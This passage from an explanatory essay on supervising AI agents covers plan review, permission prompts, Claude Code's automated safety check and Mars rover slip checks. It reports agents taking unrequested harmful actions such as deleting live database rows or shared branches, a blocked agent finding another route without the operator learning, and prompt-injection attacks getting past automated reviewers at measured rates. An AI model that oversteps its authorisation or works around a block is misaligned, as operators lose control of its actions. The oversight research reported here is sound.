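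The wording may already have changed. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, known as NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and review it every year after that. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum pushes the military to adopt AI faster and reverses several of the previous administration's oversight requirements. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for revising the directive's definitions without starting over. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the new version has to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, and commanders at every level remain personally accountable. A weapon could meet both conditions without having to stop at the edge of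 the square, so it matters whether any new text keeps the sentence about ending the engagement or asking the operator.

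## Reviewing plans and approving actions before they happen

A software agent can ask a person before it acts, much as a subordinate explains a plan to a commander. In plan review, the person approves, changes or rejects the whole plan before work starts. With a permission prompt, the agent asks the person to approve one action just before it runs. With either method the agent waits for an answer, so the operator doesn't have to rush to make corrections within a correction window, though they may not use the time to check what they are approving.

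### What the person gets to see

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to delete the old test accounts from the shop's database. The agent's plan is to find accounts nobody has used for a year, save a copy of them, and delete them. The owner can see from the plan that the agent has taken "test accounts" to mean "unused accounts" and would delete the accounts of real customers who haven't bought anything lately.

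With permission prompts, the owner would see one database command at a time. The first only looks up accounts by the date of their last login, which seems harmless. But the command to delete them includes the name of the database, so an owner who meant the practice copy could notice if it was about to run on the live one. They couldn't catch this mistake from the plan, which reads only "delete them."

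Reviewing a plan is the better way to catch a misread goal or a bad method. It can also reveal steps that do harm only in combination, such as copying the customer list to a file and later uploading that file to a public site. An approval prompt is better for catching a wrong target or an action the agent hadn't foreseen when it wrote the plan.

Reviewing plans and approving actions also use attention differently. A person reads a plan once, for several minutes, while still thinking about the task. Approval prompts take seconds each, but a long session can produce hundreds, each interrupting something else. In an experiment described below, developers and their agents took 8.2 minutes on average to review and revise a plan with ordinary tools. Dividing that time among 100 prompts would allow about five seconds for each.

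### How often people say no

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented.

Careful reviewers could also approve 97 percent of commands, if that many were safe, and Anthropic accepts that most of the prompts probably concern routine commands. Users' settings are better evidence of how closely people review commands. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically, and many of these rules covered tools such as Python that can run almost anything. About 62 percent had at some point turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts off.

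The 39 percent suggests that people at least read plans, but it doesn't measure how many errors they find. Someone may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different database or have just thought of another feature. People also tend to request plans for larger and less certain jobs, where there is more to disagree about. Rejection rates differ between products too. Engineers using HULA, another coding system, approved 82 percent of its plans, according to Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*. Researchers need to know which plans or commands are bad before they can measure how many of them people catch.

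### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands in permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check, a program that decides whether an action may go ahead.

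The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6 percent), and the check blocked it 937 times (89 percent). Anthropic reports that the check blocked the command 800 times when testers approved it, and that testers refused it 6 times when the check allowed it. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
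| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the testers and the check to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused just 5 percent of the commands the check let through, so people reviewing this way would be a poor backup for it.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may already have been the fastest clickers. Habit is still the most likely explanation. One developer interviewed by Felder and colleagues said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes."

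The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code or customers of their own to lose, and they might have checked a command more carefully if it had targeted their own project. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, while a real agent's mistake often looks like a sensible next step. The study could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well people catch real mistakes, and its results can't show which.

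Anthropic was also studying its own product, a week before making it the default for many customers. An outside group should repeat the experiment with commands that Anthropic hasn't chosen. But a modest bias couldn't explain a gap between 14 and 89 percent, so the check probably does work better than habitual clicking. The 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of how often an experienced developer would catch a dangerous command in a system they know well.

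Anthropic's evidence from real work is weaker. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. The agent had done something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. But users choose which method to use. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the payroll company Gusto describes going back to manual approval for work on live systems, where a mistake can do the most damage. If many people do this, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both methods were equally good at preventing it.

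### How the automated check decides

The check is the main part of Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, and by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

The system first checks each action against the user's rules, which can forbid it or require asking the user every time. It then allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a second language model.

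That model must determine what the action would actually do and whether the user has authorized it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account written before the default changed, explains that the model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. The explanations could persuade the model that a deletion was safe, and the results could include a web page with instructions meant to mislead it. Anthropic has since given the model some facts about the agent's environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

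More than twenty rules describe what to block, including mass deletion, sending internal data elsewhere, disabling security logs and changing shared systems without review. The model that checks the agent's actions treats anything the agent decided for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code project), and the agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server. The check would block the deletion because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

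To save time, the model first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first check wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the second check cut this to 0.4 percent. But the second check also cleared some dangerous actions. In 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far, it raised the share that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent.

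When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the decision returns to the person. If nobody is there to ask, as in an automated job, the program ends.

Outside groups have also tested the check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding work. The check missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in what they read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent succeeded when the same agent ran with no permission checks, so the test could show little benefit. The results for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, are more informative about automated review in general. Attacks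 on the version available in July succeeded 19.03 percent of the time when it had full access and 5.83 percent when its own automatic reviewer was on.

### Intent the operator never sees applied

The check missed about nine of the 52 real cases, or 17 percent, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of these misses, the check identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the operator had consented. For instance, an operator who says "clean up the PR" wants a proposed code change tidied, but hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. So the check is weakest at judging what the operator meant.

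Some of those 52 cases are in the collection because an employee refused the action at a permission prompt. People working on their own systems had therefore stopped dangerous actions, some of which the check may have missed. These refusals qualify the impression from the tester study that a person adds almost nothing. They also help explain why Anthropic still advises users not to simply replace careful human review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure with auto mode. A person may know things that appear nowhere in the conversation, such as that the branch called "old" holds next month's release.

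The check arguably protects the operator's intent because it enforces limits that most people want but rarely write down, such as not deleting what they didn't mention. It does this as well on the five-hundredth action as on the first. The protection matters most to someone who would otherwise have switched off every approval prompt.

The objection is that the operator no longer sees the decision to allow or block an action. Operators can learn something from a prompt even when they approve the action, for example that the agent is working in a folder they had forgotten about. They can learn even more from a block. If the agent tries to delete branches on the server, the request was probably ambiguous, but if the agent is blocked and quickly finds another route, it may finish without the operator learning this. The operator then has no reason to word the next request more carefully.

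The check also covers only a small part of what an operator can intend. The refund function that paid back the list price would pass, because writing it is an ordinary edit inside the project that destroys nothing and sends nothing outside the operator's systems. The check guards against certain kinds of damage, but the operator still needs another way to find out whether the agent is doing the right job.

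People who had been approving everything lose little, because they were barely looking at the decisions. Careful reviewers lose more, and some still do part of the reviewing themselves. The engineer at Gusto verifies each action by hand when a session can change live infrastructure. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his own coding, but reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at Garner Health has set the check never to approve emails or messages to other people. According to Vorwerck, Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, so these engineers have far fewer prompts to read.

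### Editing a plan can make it worse

People give plans more attention than prompts, but that helps only if they can tell good plans from bad ones. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill, which an agent carried out in a simulation. About half the participants could edit the agent's plan. Separately, about half could check and change each action as it came up, which made four groups. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three were flawed.

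The table gives the share of runs with a correct result for three of the tasks and for all six together.

| Task | No involvement | Edit the plan | Check each action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (sound plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (sound plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

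The currency plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it never made the second exchange. Splitting the step would have fixed this, but few people did so. The alarm plan already worked, and people who edited it made it worse. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only people checking its actions could correct that. Overall, the four groups' results were too similar to show that either kind of involvement helped.

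People were also poor at recognizing flawed plans. Depending on the task and group, 79 to 97 percent of those who couldn't edit trusted each flawed plan to produce a correct result. Being able to edit didn't make people's trust more accurate, and it increased mental demand and frustration. One participant wrote that they had mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine."

Even with a top-rated plan, the result was wrong in 235 of 717 runs, about a third. In nearly all of these failures, the agent had filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action.

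These failure rates are out of date because the agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far behind current models. Better agents write sound plans more often, so the alarm task is probably the more typical case today. Most edits would have nothing to repair, and the occasional flaw would appear in an otherwise sound plan. There is no obvious reason to think people have become better at spotting such flaws.

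### Planning together

A reviewer can help a lot when they know something the agent doesn't. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) estimated how much in *Magentic-UI*, using language models to simulate users. Magentic-UI, the web agent that struggled with aquarium prices earlier, correctly answered 30.3 percent of 162 test questions when working alone. It reached 51.9 percent with a simulated user that had a human-written solution plan and was told not to reveal the answer, and 42.6 percent with one that had no extra information but used a stronger model.

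These users could also help when the agent got stuck and supply an answer when it had none, so not all of the gain comes from planning. The first user also revealed the answer in about 6 percent of tasks. The results are best read as showing what an attentive, well-informed partner could add. He and colleagues' participants are a better guide to what ordinary users do.

The 12 people who ordered pizza and compared aquarium passes with Magentic-UI often edited its plans, usually to add a personal preference. Several participants said the agent then failed to follow their changes. Their reasons for editing support the suspicion that many plan rejections in Claude Code aren't prompted by errors the user noticed.

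Magentic-UI decides when to ask permission based on whether an action can be undone. It never asks before scrolling, always asks before uploading a file, and lets a model judge doubtful cases such as clicking a button. Six of the 12 participants thought it needn't ask before putting something in a shopping cart, but participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Four wanted a third choice besides yes and no. With only those two, someone who wants the pizza but with a different topping has to refuse and then explain.

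Cocoa, a research assistant built by Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024), lets scientists change the plan after work has begun. They can assign each step to the agent or to themselves, correct the result of a step, and rewrite the steps that follow. Sixteen researchers used both Cocoa and an ordinary chat assistant on questions from their own projects. They rated Cocoa easier to steer (a median of 4 out of 5, against 3) and about as easy to use. In Cocoa, they edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and reassigned 15. They spent 34 percent of their time passively reading results with Cocoa, compared with 54 percent with the chat assistant.

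These figures show that people will take part in planning if the tool makes it convenient, but not that the results were better. Participants rated the two systems almost equally useful. In the laboratory, most people gave nearly every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week in their own work, they kept more steps for themselves, especially deep reading and decisions about the main idea. Short experiments may therefore underestimate how much control people want once they know what an agent can do.

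### Promises that survive into the work

Many developers skim the plans they approve. Six of the ten people Felder and colleagues interviewed described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or approving them without careful review, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Another realized that reading a section they had skipped would have saved them 30 minutes later.

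Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, an editor that picks out the parts of a coding plan most worth checking and lets the developer comment on each one. In their experiment, 16 developers each planned two new features for a program that stores bookmarks, one with Waypoint and one with the plan mode built into Claude Code or Codex. The agents then carried out all 32 plans without help.

| | Built-in plan mode | Waypoint |
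|---|---|---|
| Time to review and revise | 8.2 min | 18.0 min |
| Separate comments and requests | 54 | 83 |
| ...about tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| ...about what the software must do | 7 | 15 |
| ...about how the plan was presented | 12 | 7 |
| Developers' accepted requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

So developers spent more than twice as long and asked for more of the things that matter. The last row is the most interesting, because correcting a plan has no effect if the agent later ignores the correction. Of the seven requests the agent dropped under the built-in modes, six concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages, which an agent can skip without breaking the feature. Waypoint also made the agent go through a list of criteria as it worked, and that list may have contributed more to the better record than the review did.

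Every version, including 16 that agents wrote without a plan, passed all the researchers' tests of the required behavior. One version passed even though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes. The tests were therefore too narrow to show whether the extra ten minutes led to better software.

Developers were more willing to let the agent proceed with a Waypoint plan, but they did no better on a short quiz about the plan and the code. Similarly, when people saw polished displays of finished work, those who missed an error grew more confident. The developers' extra confidence is less worrying because they also requested more tests, and most of those requests were kept.

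### What a plan should contain

Developers often save agents' plans alongside their code. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that these plans most often contain the steps, the files involved and how to test the result, and proposes that every plan include at least these. That is enough to tell an agent what to do, but a person deciding whether to approve the plan also needs to know its assumptions, what the agent must not change and which actions can't be undone.

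Suppose a photographer asks an agent to free up space on a server. The agent's plan might read "find duplicate photos, delete them, check the free space." The photographer would find it hard to object to that plan, but the following additions would give them something to judge.

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption, with evidence | The nightly backup covers this server. The settings file lists it, but nobody has checked that last night's backup worked. |
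| Assumption, without evidence | Two photos with the same name and size are identical. If this is false, the agent will delete originals. |
| Not examined | The agent couldn't open the folder shared with the print shop. |
| Constraints | Leave client albums alone. Don't rename anything the website links to. |
| Irreversible step | Step 2 deletes about 9,000 files permanently. |
| Test of success | 200 gigabytes are free, and every photo on the website still opens. |

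The second assumption is most likely to make the photographer stop, since cameras reuse file names. Waypoint's plans separate assumptions in this way, with evidence, a later test or the consequence of being wrong given for each. They also list what the agent couldn't reach. One developer in the interviews had received a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction described deep in another team's documents. If the plan had listed those documents as unsearched, someone might have mentioned the restriction.

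Written constraints let the operator look for what is missing. The photographer may see "client albums" and remember the competition entries, which they didn't think of while typing the request.

If the plan marks which steps are irreversible, the agent can ask for permission only before those steps. Once the photographer approves the plan, the agent could search and compare files without asking, then stop before the deletion and show the actual list of files. A single important prompt should get more attention than the last of 50, though no experiment described here has tested combining plan approval with a single prompt. If the agent finds 40,000 duplicates instead of the expected 9,000, it should point out the difference in the prompt, because the photographer approved a smaller deletion.

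The test of success needs to cover likely side effects as well as the request. A test that checks only whether 200 gigabytes are free would pass even if the agent had deleted the whole website. A program can also check for a likely side effect by testing that every photo still opens. A person has to judge some results, such as whether an album still looks right, and Waypoint marks these so that the agent can't tick them off itself. In the experiment, 49 of the 210 criteria in Waypoint's plans needed a person's judgment.

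All of this has to be short. One developer in the interviews would read at most a page before accepting, and a participant in He and colleagues' study complained that the plans were "far, far too detailed." Waypoint therefore shows assumptions, decisions and tests, and collapses the instructions that only the agent needs. The photographer would read six lines and open the list of 9,000 file names only if one of those lines looked wrong.

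## Checkpoints, limits and progress reports during the work

An approved plan can still fail once the work begins. On April 26, 2005, NASA's Mars rover Opportunity was nearly 40 meters into a 90-meter drive that people on Earth had planned when its wheels began to slip in a small dune. *Opportunity Begins Careful Rollout* (2005) reports that the wheels kept turning, enough times to cover the remaining distance, and that the rover stopped only after a turn at the end of the drive went wrong. By then the wheels were more than 10 centimeters deep in the sand. Getting the rover out took more than five weeks, according to JPL's *Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'* (2005).

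Opportunity's operators usually sent it precise steps once a day, such as "drive forward 2.34 meters," rather than a vague goal. Commands this detailed should let an operator catch an error by comparing the machine's position with its planned position. But on that drive the rover's software estimated its position by counting wheel turns, so its record showed the drive going to plan. The corridor alarm in the tunnel example would also have failed to go off if it had relied on wheel turns.

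In David's *A Mars Rover's Great Escape*, Steve Squyres, the scientist in charge of the rovers' instruments, called Opportunity's drive a "blind drive", meaning that nobody checks the rover's forward progress or looks for obstacles. Driving this way is fast, and it had seemed safe because Opportunity had already crossed many similar dunes.

### Comparing the wheels with the ground

A checkpoint is a point where work stops until a person or program has compared progress with what the operator wanted. After the rover escaped, its team added a checkpoint every 5 meters on sandy ground (Maimone, Cheng and Matthies, *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers*).

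At each checkpoint, the rover photographs the ground with a pair of cameras, and software picks out distinctive points such as the corners of rocks. The difference between the two pictures gives the distance to each point. The rover then drives 20 centimeters, takes another pair of pictures and finds the same points again. The software calculates which movement best explains how the points have shifted, and compares it with how far the wheels turned:

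slip = 1 − (distance moved ÷ distance the wheels turned)

Slip is zero if the wheels grip perfectly and 100 percent if they spin in place. Spirit, the mission's other rover, once measured 125 percent on a steep slope because it was sliding backward while trying to climb.

In October 2005 the team planned a 45-meter drive for Opportunity, with slip checks every 5 meters for the first 35 and a slip limit of 40 percent. *Opportunity Backs Out Of Potentially Sticky Situation* (2005) reports that the first check measured 44.5 percent slip, which would mean about 11 centimeters of movement on a 20-centimeter step. This exceeded the limit, so the drive stopped, with the front wheels 4 to 5 centimeters deep. Two Martian days later the rover backed out onto rock.

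Nobody knows whether Opportunity would have got stuck again if it had kept going. But a false alarm would have delayed the rover by only a couple of days, while escaping from the April dune took 39 Martian days.

The check can fail. It needs distinctive points, and smooth sand has few, so the team pointed the cameras back at the rover's wheel tracks. On Opportunity, the software produced an estimate in 828 of 875 attempts. When it couldn't, it kept the position calculated from the wheels, which the check was meant to test. Operators therefore had to write commands that stopped the drive after too many missing estimates.

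A software agent's progress report has the same weakness if the agent is its only source, as with the incorrect log in the failed pizza order.

Each camera measurement also took nearly three minutes on the rover's slow processor. At top speed, Opportunity could drive 35 meters blind in about 17 minutes. The same distance would take roughly 38 minutes with a slip check every 5 meters, and three and a half hours with a measurement at every step. The occasional checks preserved much of the speed and limited a stuck rover to spinning its wheels for about 5 meters' worth of turns instead of 50.

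### What people and the rovers each did better

Spirit and Opportunity could also choose their own path to a goal. *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone, 2007) compares this with directed driving, in which people choose the exact path.

| Method | Top speed | What the software could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | 124 m per hour | Trouble already happening, such as too much tilt or a stalled motor |
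| Autonomous | 10–36 m per hour | Rocks, holes and steep ground ahead |
| Directed, with camera-measured position | 10 m per hour | Slipping |
| Autonomous, with camera-measured position | 6 m per hour | Obstacles ahead and slipping |

Directed driving was much faster on Mars but took more work on Earth. In the first months, people needed up to 10 hours to plan a drive of 20 to 40 meters. Later they could often plan more than 100 meters in 2 to 4 hours.

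Human operators could tell sand from rock by sight, and they could learn from a single accident. A potato-sized rock once jammed one of Spirit's wheels, and removing it took a week. More than 100 Martian days later, the operators recognized similar ground ahead and told the rover to check for slip. It detected over 90 percent slip and stopped, with rocks about to fall into a wheel. Changing the rover's software to handle a new kind of terrain would have taken months.

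The rovers had the advantage of examining the ground as they reached it. Spirit once drove over a horizon 50 meters away, onto ground nobody had seen, and steered around large rocks. But it planned only a few meters ahead, so it could get stuck in a dead end.

A long drive could take 2 to 7 hours if the rover drove autonomously the whole way, but the rovers usually had only 1.5 to 2 hours of driving a day. The team therefore directed the rover as far as people could see a safe path and let it find its own way after that. It might cover 50 meters in the first 25 minutes and another 20 in the following hour.

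Giving Opportunity a goal in April probably wouldn't have kept it out of the dune. The software identified obstacles by their shape, and Biesiadecki and colleagues note that this dune wasn't that kind of obstacle. The drive's planners had also judged the dunes safe. A slip check would have helped whether the software or the planners chose the route, because it doesn't depend on that choice being right.

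### What should trigger a check

The rovers had checks of several kinds, and each has an equivalent for software agents.

| Trigger | On the rovers | For a software agent | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | End the drive after a set time | Report every hour | Harm done between reports |
| Milestone | Measure slip every 5 meters | Show the page design before writing the code | A milestone the machine wrongly reports reaching |
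| Event | Stop if the rover tilts too far | Ask before sending an email | Events nobody put on the list |
| The machine's own uncertainty | Stop if no path ahead looks safe enough | Ask which of two customers named Lee the user means | Errors the machine makes confidently |

These triggers work best together. For instance, an agent that gets stuck before its next milestone may never report anything, so it also needs a time limit.

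A check can work without the operator. In 2004 the team set a limit on how far Opportunity's suspension could bend, and the software checked it eight times a second. If a wheel dropped into an unseen hole, the rover stopped, backed up several meters and continued more slowly in autonomous mode. Waiting for instructions from Earth would have used up the rest of the day.

The limit also has to suit the conditions. The team first tried a 40 percent slip limit on Spirit too, but it stopped the rover too often because Spirit was climbing hills where slip of up to 50 percent was common. The team then raised the limit to nearly 100 percent. On Opportunity's flatter ground, the highest slip on the drive before the October stop had been 2.5 percent, so 44.5 percent was a clear sign of trouble. For a software agent, a limit of 50 deleted files might be far too high in a folder of contracts and far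 too low in a folder of temporary files.

### How often to check

A simple model can weigh the cost of checking against the cost of leaving errors alone. Suppose each check takes *c* hours, errors arise at a rate of *r* per hour, and each error costs *d* hours of rework for every hour until someone finds it. If there is a check every *T* hours and it finds every error, an error waits for half an interval on average. The cost per hour of work is then

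c/T + rdT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2c ÷ rd)

In an invented example, a check takes 3 minutes (*c* = 0.05), the agent makes one error every ten hours (*r* = 0.1), and each hour of delay adds an hour of rework (*d* = 1). The best interval between checks is 1 hour.

If each check finds only half the errors present, an error goes undetected for an average of 1.5 intervals, half an interval before the first check and a full one after it. This shortens the best interval to √(c ÷ 1.5rd), or about 35 minutes.

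| Interval | Minutes lost per hour if checks find every error | Minutes lost per hour if checks find half |
|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 12.8 | 14.3 |
| 35 min | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| 1 h | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 h | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 4 h | 12.8 | 36.8 |

These numbers are only an illustration, and few operators would know their own values of *r* and *d*. A rough guess often seems good enough, because in the table, doubling the interval from one hour to two loses only another minute and a half per hour when checks are reliable. When checks are unreliable, checking too often is safer than checking too rarely.

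The model also makes two doubtful assumptions. One is that each check has a fresh chance of finding an error that earlier checks missed. But a person who accepted a wrong ticket price because it looked reasonable will probably accept it again an hour later. A different kind of check, such as a program that compares the price with the museum's website, may help more than having the same person look again.

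The model also assumes that errors are equally likely at any time, although an agent that misreads a goal usually does so at the start. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured how quickly corrections lose their value by giving agents missing information at different points in more than 6,000 runs. When the goal was clarified early, agents succeeded within three attempts 78 percent of the time, but clarifying it after 10 percent of the work made almost no difference. Information about inputs, such as which file to use, stayed useful until about halfway. Past the midpoint, agents did worse with any kind of clarification than with none.

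So on a ten-hour job, an hourly check could come too late to correct a misread goal. The operator should check the agent's understanding of the goal in the first few minutes, then space out the later checks. The result also suggests that late corrections can do harm when an agent tries to fit them into work it has already done, though the operator could still stop the run and restart with a better request.

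### Actions that can't wait for the next check

The formula doesn't work for actions that nobody can undo. If an agent emails the wrong price to 5,000 customers, most of the harm happens as soon as the emails go out, so finding the mistake after 5 minutes instead of 50 prevents little of it. If such mistakes happen *s* times an hour and each costs *L*, they add *sL* to the hourly cost however often the operator checks afterwards. The check therefore has to come just before the action.

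An agent that has to stop only before irreversible actions needn't stop often. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a language model classified nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models, and judged only 0.8 percent of them irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would have to stop about four times. But about half the actions were in software engineering, where people can undo a lot. An agent that answers customers' emails would have to stop much more often.

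### Questions from the agent

Agents can also create checkpoints by asking questions. In the same study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it.

Claude also sorted its reasons for stopping. In 35 percent of cases, it offered the user a choice between approaches. In 21 percent, it needed test results or other diagnostic information, and in 13 percent, it wanted to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The rest included requests for passwords or access (12 percent) and for approval (11 percent).

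Claude asks more questions as tasks get harder, which is encouraging but doesn't show that it asks the right ones. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessarily, and that features such as plan mode may affect the numbers. Timing is a particular concern because, in the incomplete office tasks, the first question came about halfway through on average, too late for an answer about the goal to help much.

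An agent that doesn't notice a gap won't ask about it, just as Opportunity's software didn't stop the rover while its wheels were turning normally. An agent's questions are therefore a useful addition to the checks an operator sets, but a poor replacement for them.

### Do experienced users supervise better?

Anthropic also compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more often. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. (A turn is the work the agent does between one stop and the next, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.)

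Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving every action and instead step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since a user who interrupts one turn in eleven is paying attention at least some of the time.

Experienced users can interrupt an agent more often without catching more errors. Someone who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing one, while someone who has switched off approvals has to interrupt. Suppose that, over 100 turns each, a new user refuses 6 actions and interrupts 5 times, while an experienced user refuses none and interrupts 9 times. The experienced user interrupts nearly twice as often but makes 9 corrections rather than 11. Turns without approvals may also contain more work, which would give the user more to interrupt.

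Many interruptions aren't corrections. Users stopped the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of cases. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, they had already got enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about what they wanted.

Anthropic's further explanations are that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that Claude Code's default settings at the time made new users approve each action. Anthropic made automated review the default in August 2026, so a session without manual approval is now weaker evidence of how much its user trusts the agent.

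In the same study, interventions among Anthropic's own employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this fall as good news and the rise in interruptions among experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both readings could be right, but then a rise or fall in interruptions isn't enough to show whether supervision has improved. A better test would plant known errors and count how many each group catches, as the company later did with dangerous commands.

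### Helping people follow the work

An operator who isn't approving each action needs another way to see what the agent is doing. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that shows each running agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. The user can open a desk to see the agent's recent actions, a timeline of how it spent its time and the files it has made. The user can also interrupt with a message, edit the task for the agent to read after its current turn, or hand the job to a stronger model.

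In a test, eight people answered questions about what agents had done, using AgentGUI for one run and an ordinary dashboard for another. They took 90 seconds per question and got 93 percent right with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80 percent with the dashboard. One person scored 50 percent with the dashboard. Without that session, the dashboard's average would have been about 84 percent, so the gain in speed is more convincing than the gain in accuracy.

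All the runs were finished, and the quiz included hints on where to look. The study therefore suggests that AgentGUI helps an operator who already has a question, which would shorten the understanding step of a correction. It doesn't show whether people would notice an error they weren't looking for or steer a running agent better.

AgentGUI can also have a language model check the work. This "manager" turns the task into a list of requirements, looks for evidence in the agent's record and files, and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. Zhao and colleagues tested it with small models that had to produce 15 files from an invented patient's records.

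| Size of the working model (billions of parameters) | Completion before the check | After one check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% | 26% |
| 2 | 54% | 70% |
| 4 | 44% | 78% |
| 9 | 92% | 98% |

The largest gain came from catching missing files. The 4-billion-parameter model tended to save files to a location that the system didn't allow, so some of them were never created. The manager, like the slip check, found the problem by looking at the result instead of relying on the agent's record. The score counted only whether the files existed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the manager would notice a wrong diagnosis in one of them. The manager was also a much larger model than the ones it checked, so an operator who already uses the best available model can't copy that arrangement.

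### Waits of a minute or two

Many agents work for a minute or two at a time, which is an awkward wait for the user. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use agents daily before building Sidecar, the side panel that lists decisions an agent made without being asked. Ten often watched the agent work. One had caught it looking in the wrong folder, but most found the record of its work hard to follow. Those who switched to something else had trouble returning to the agent, and one said Twitter was the worst distraction.

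Sidecar is a panel that offers suggestions while people wait for an agent, and it offers more as the wait gets longer. In an experiment, participants spent 13 percent of their waiting time on other browser tabs with Sidecar, compared with 35 percent without it. They left the agent's tab during 7 of 63 waits with the panel and 26 of 56 without it. The panel can't change the agent's work by itself, which participants liked because they could try out half-formed ideas without the agent acting on them.

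Many participants said they paid more attention to the Sidecar panel than to the code the agent was writing, so they could miss any error the panel didn't list. Suggestions about steps too far ahead also tired people, and one participant described a loop in which following up one suggestion brought up another. A designer without a coding background was shown choices about algorithms but wanted to know where the agent had got the spacing and the font. A panel like this probably needs to be tailored to the decisions its user can judge.

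### Changing priorities during the work

Sometimes the operator's priorities change while the agent is doing what the operator asked. If the planner has adjustable priorities, the operator can update them without choosing new steps. Moving between plays and waypoints instead changes how much of the method the operator specifies.

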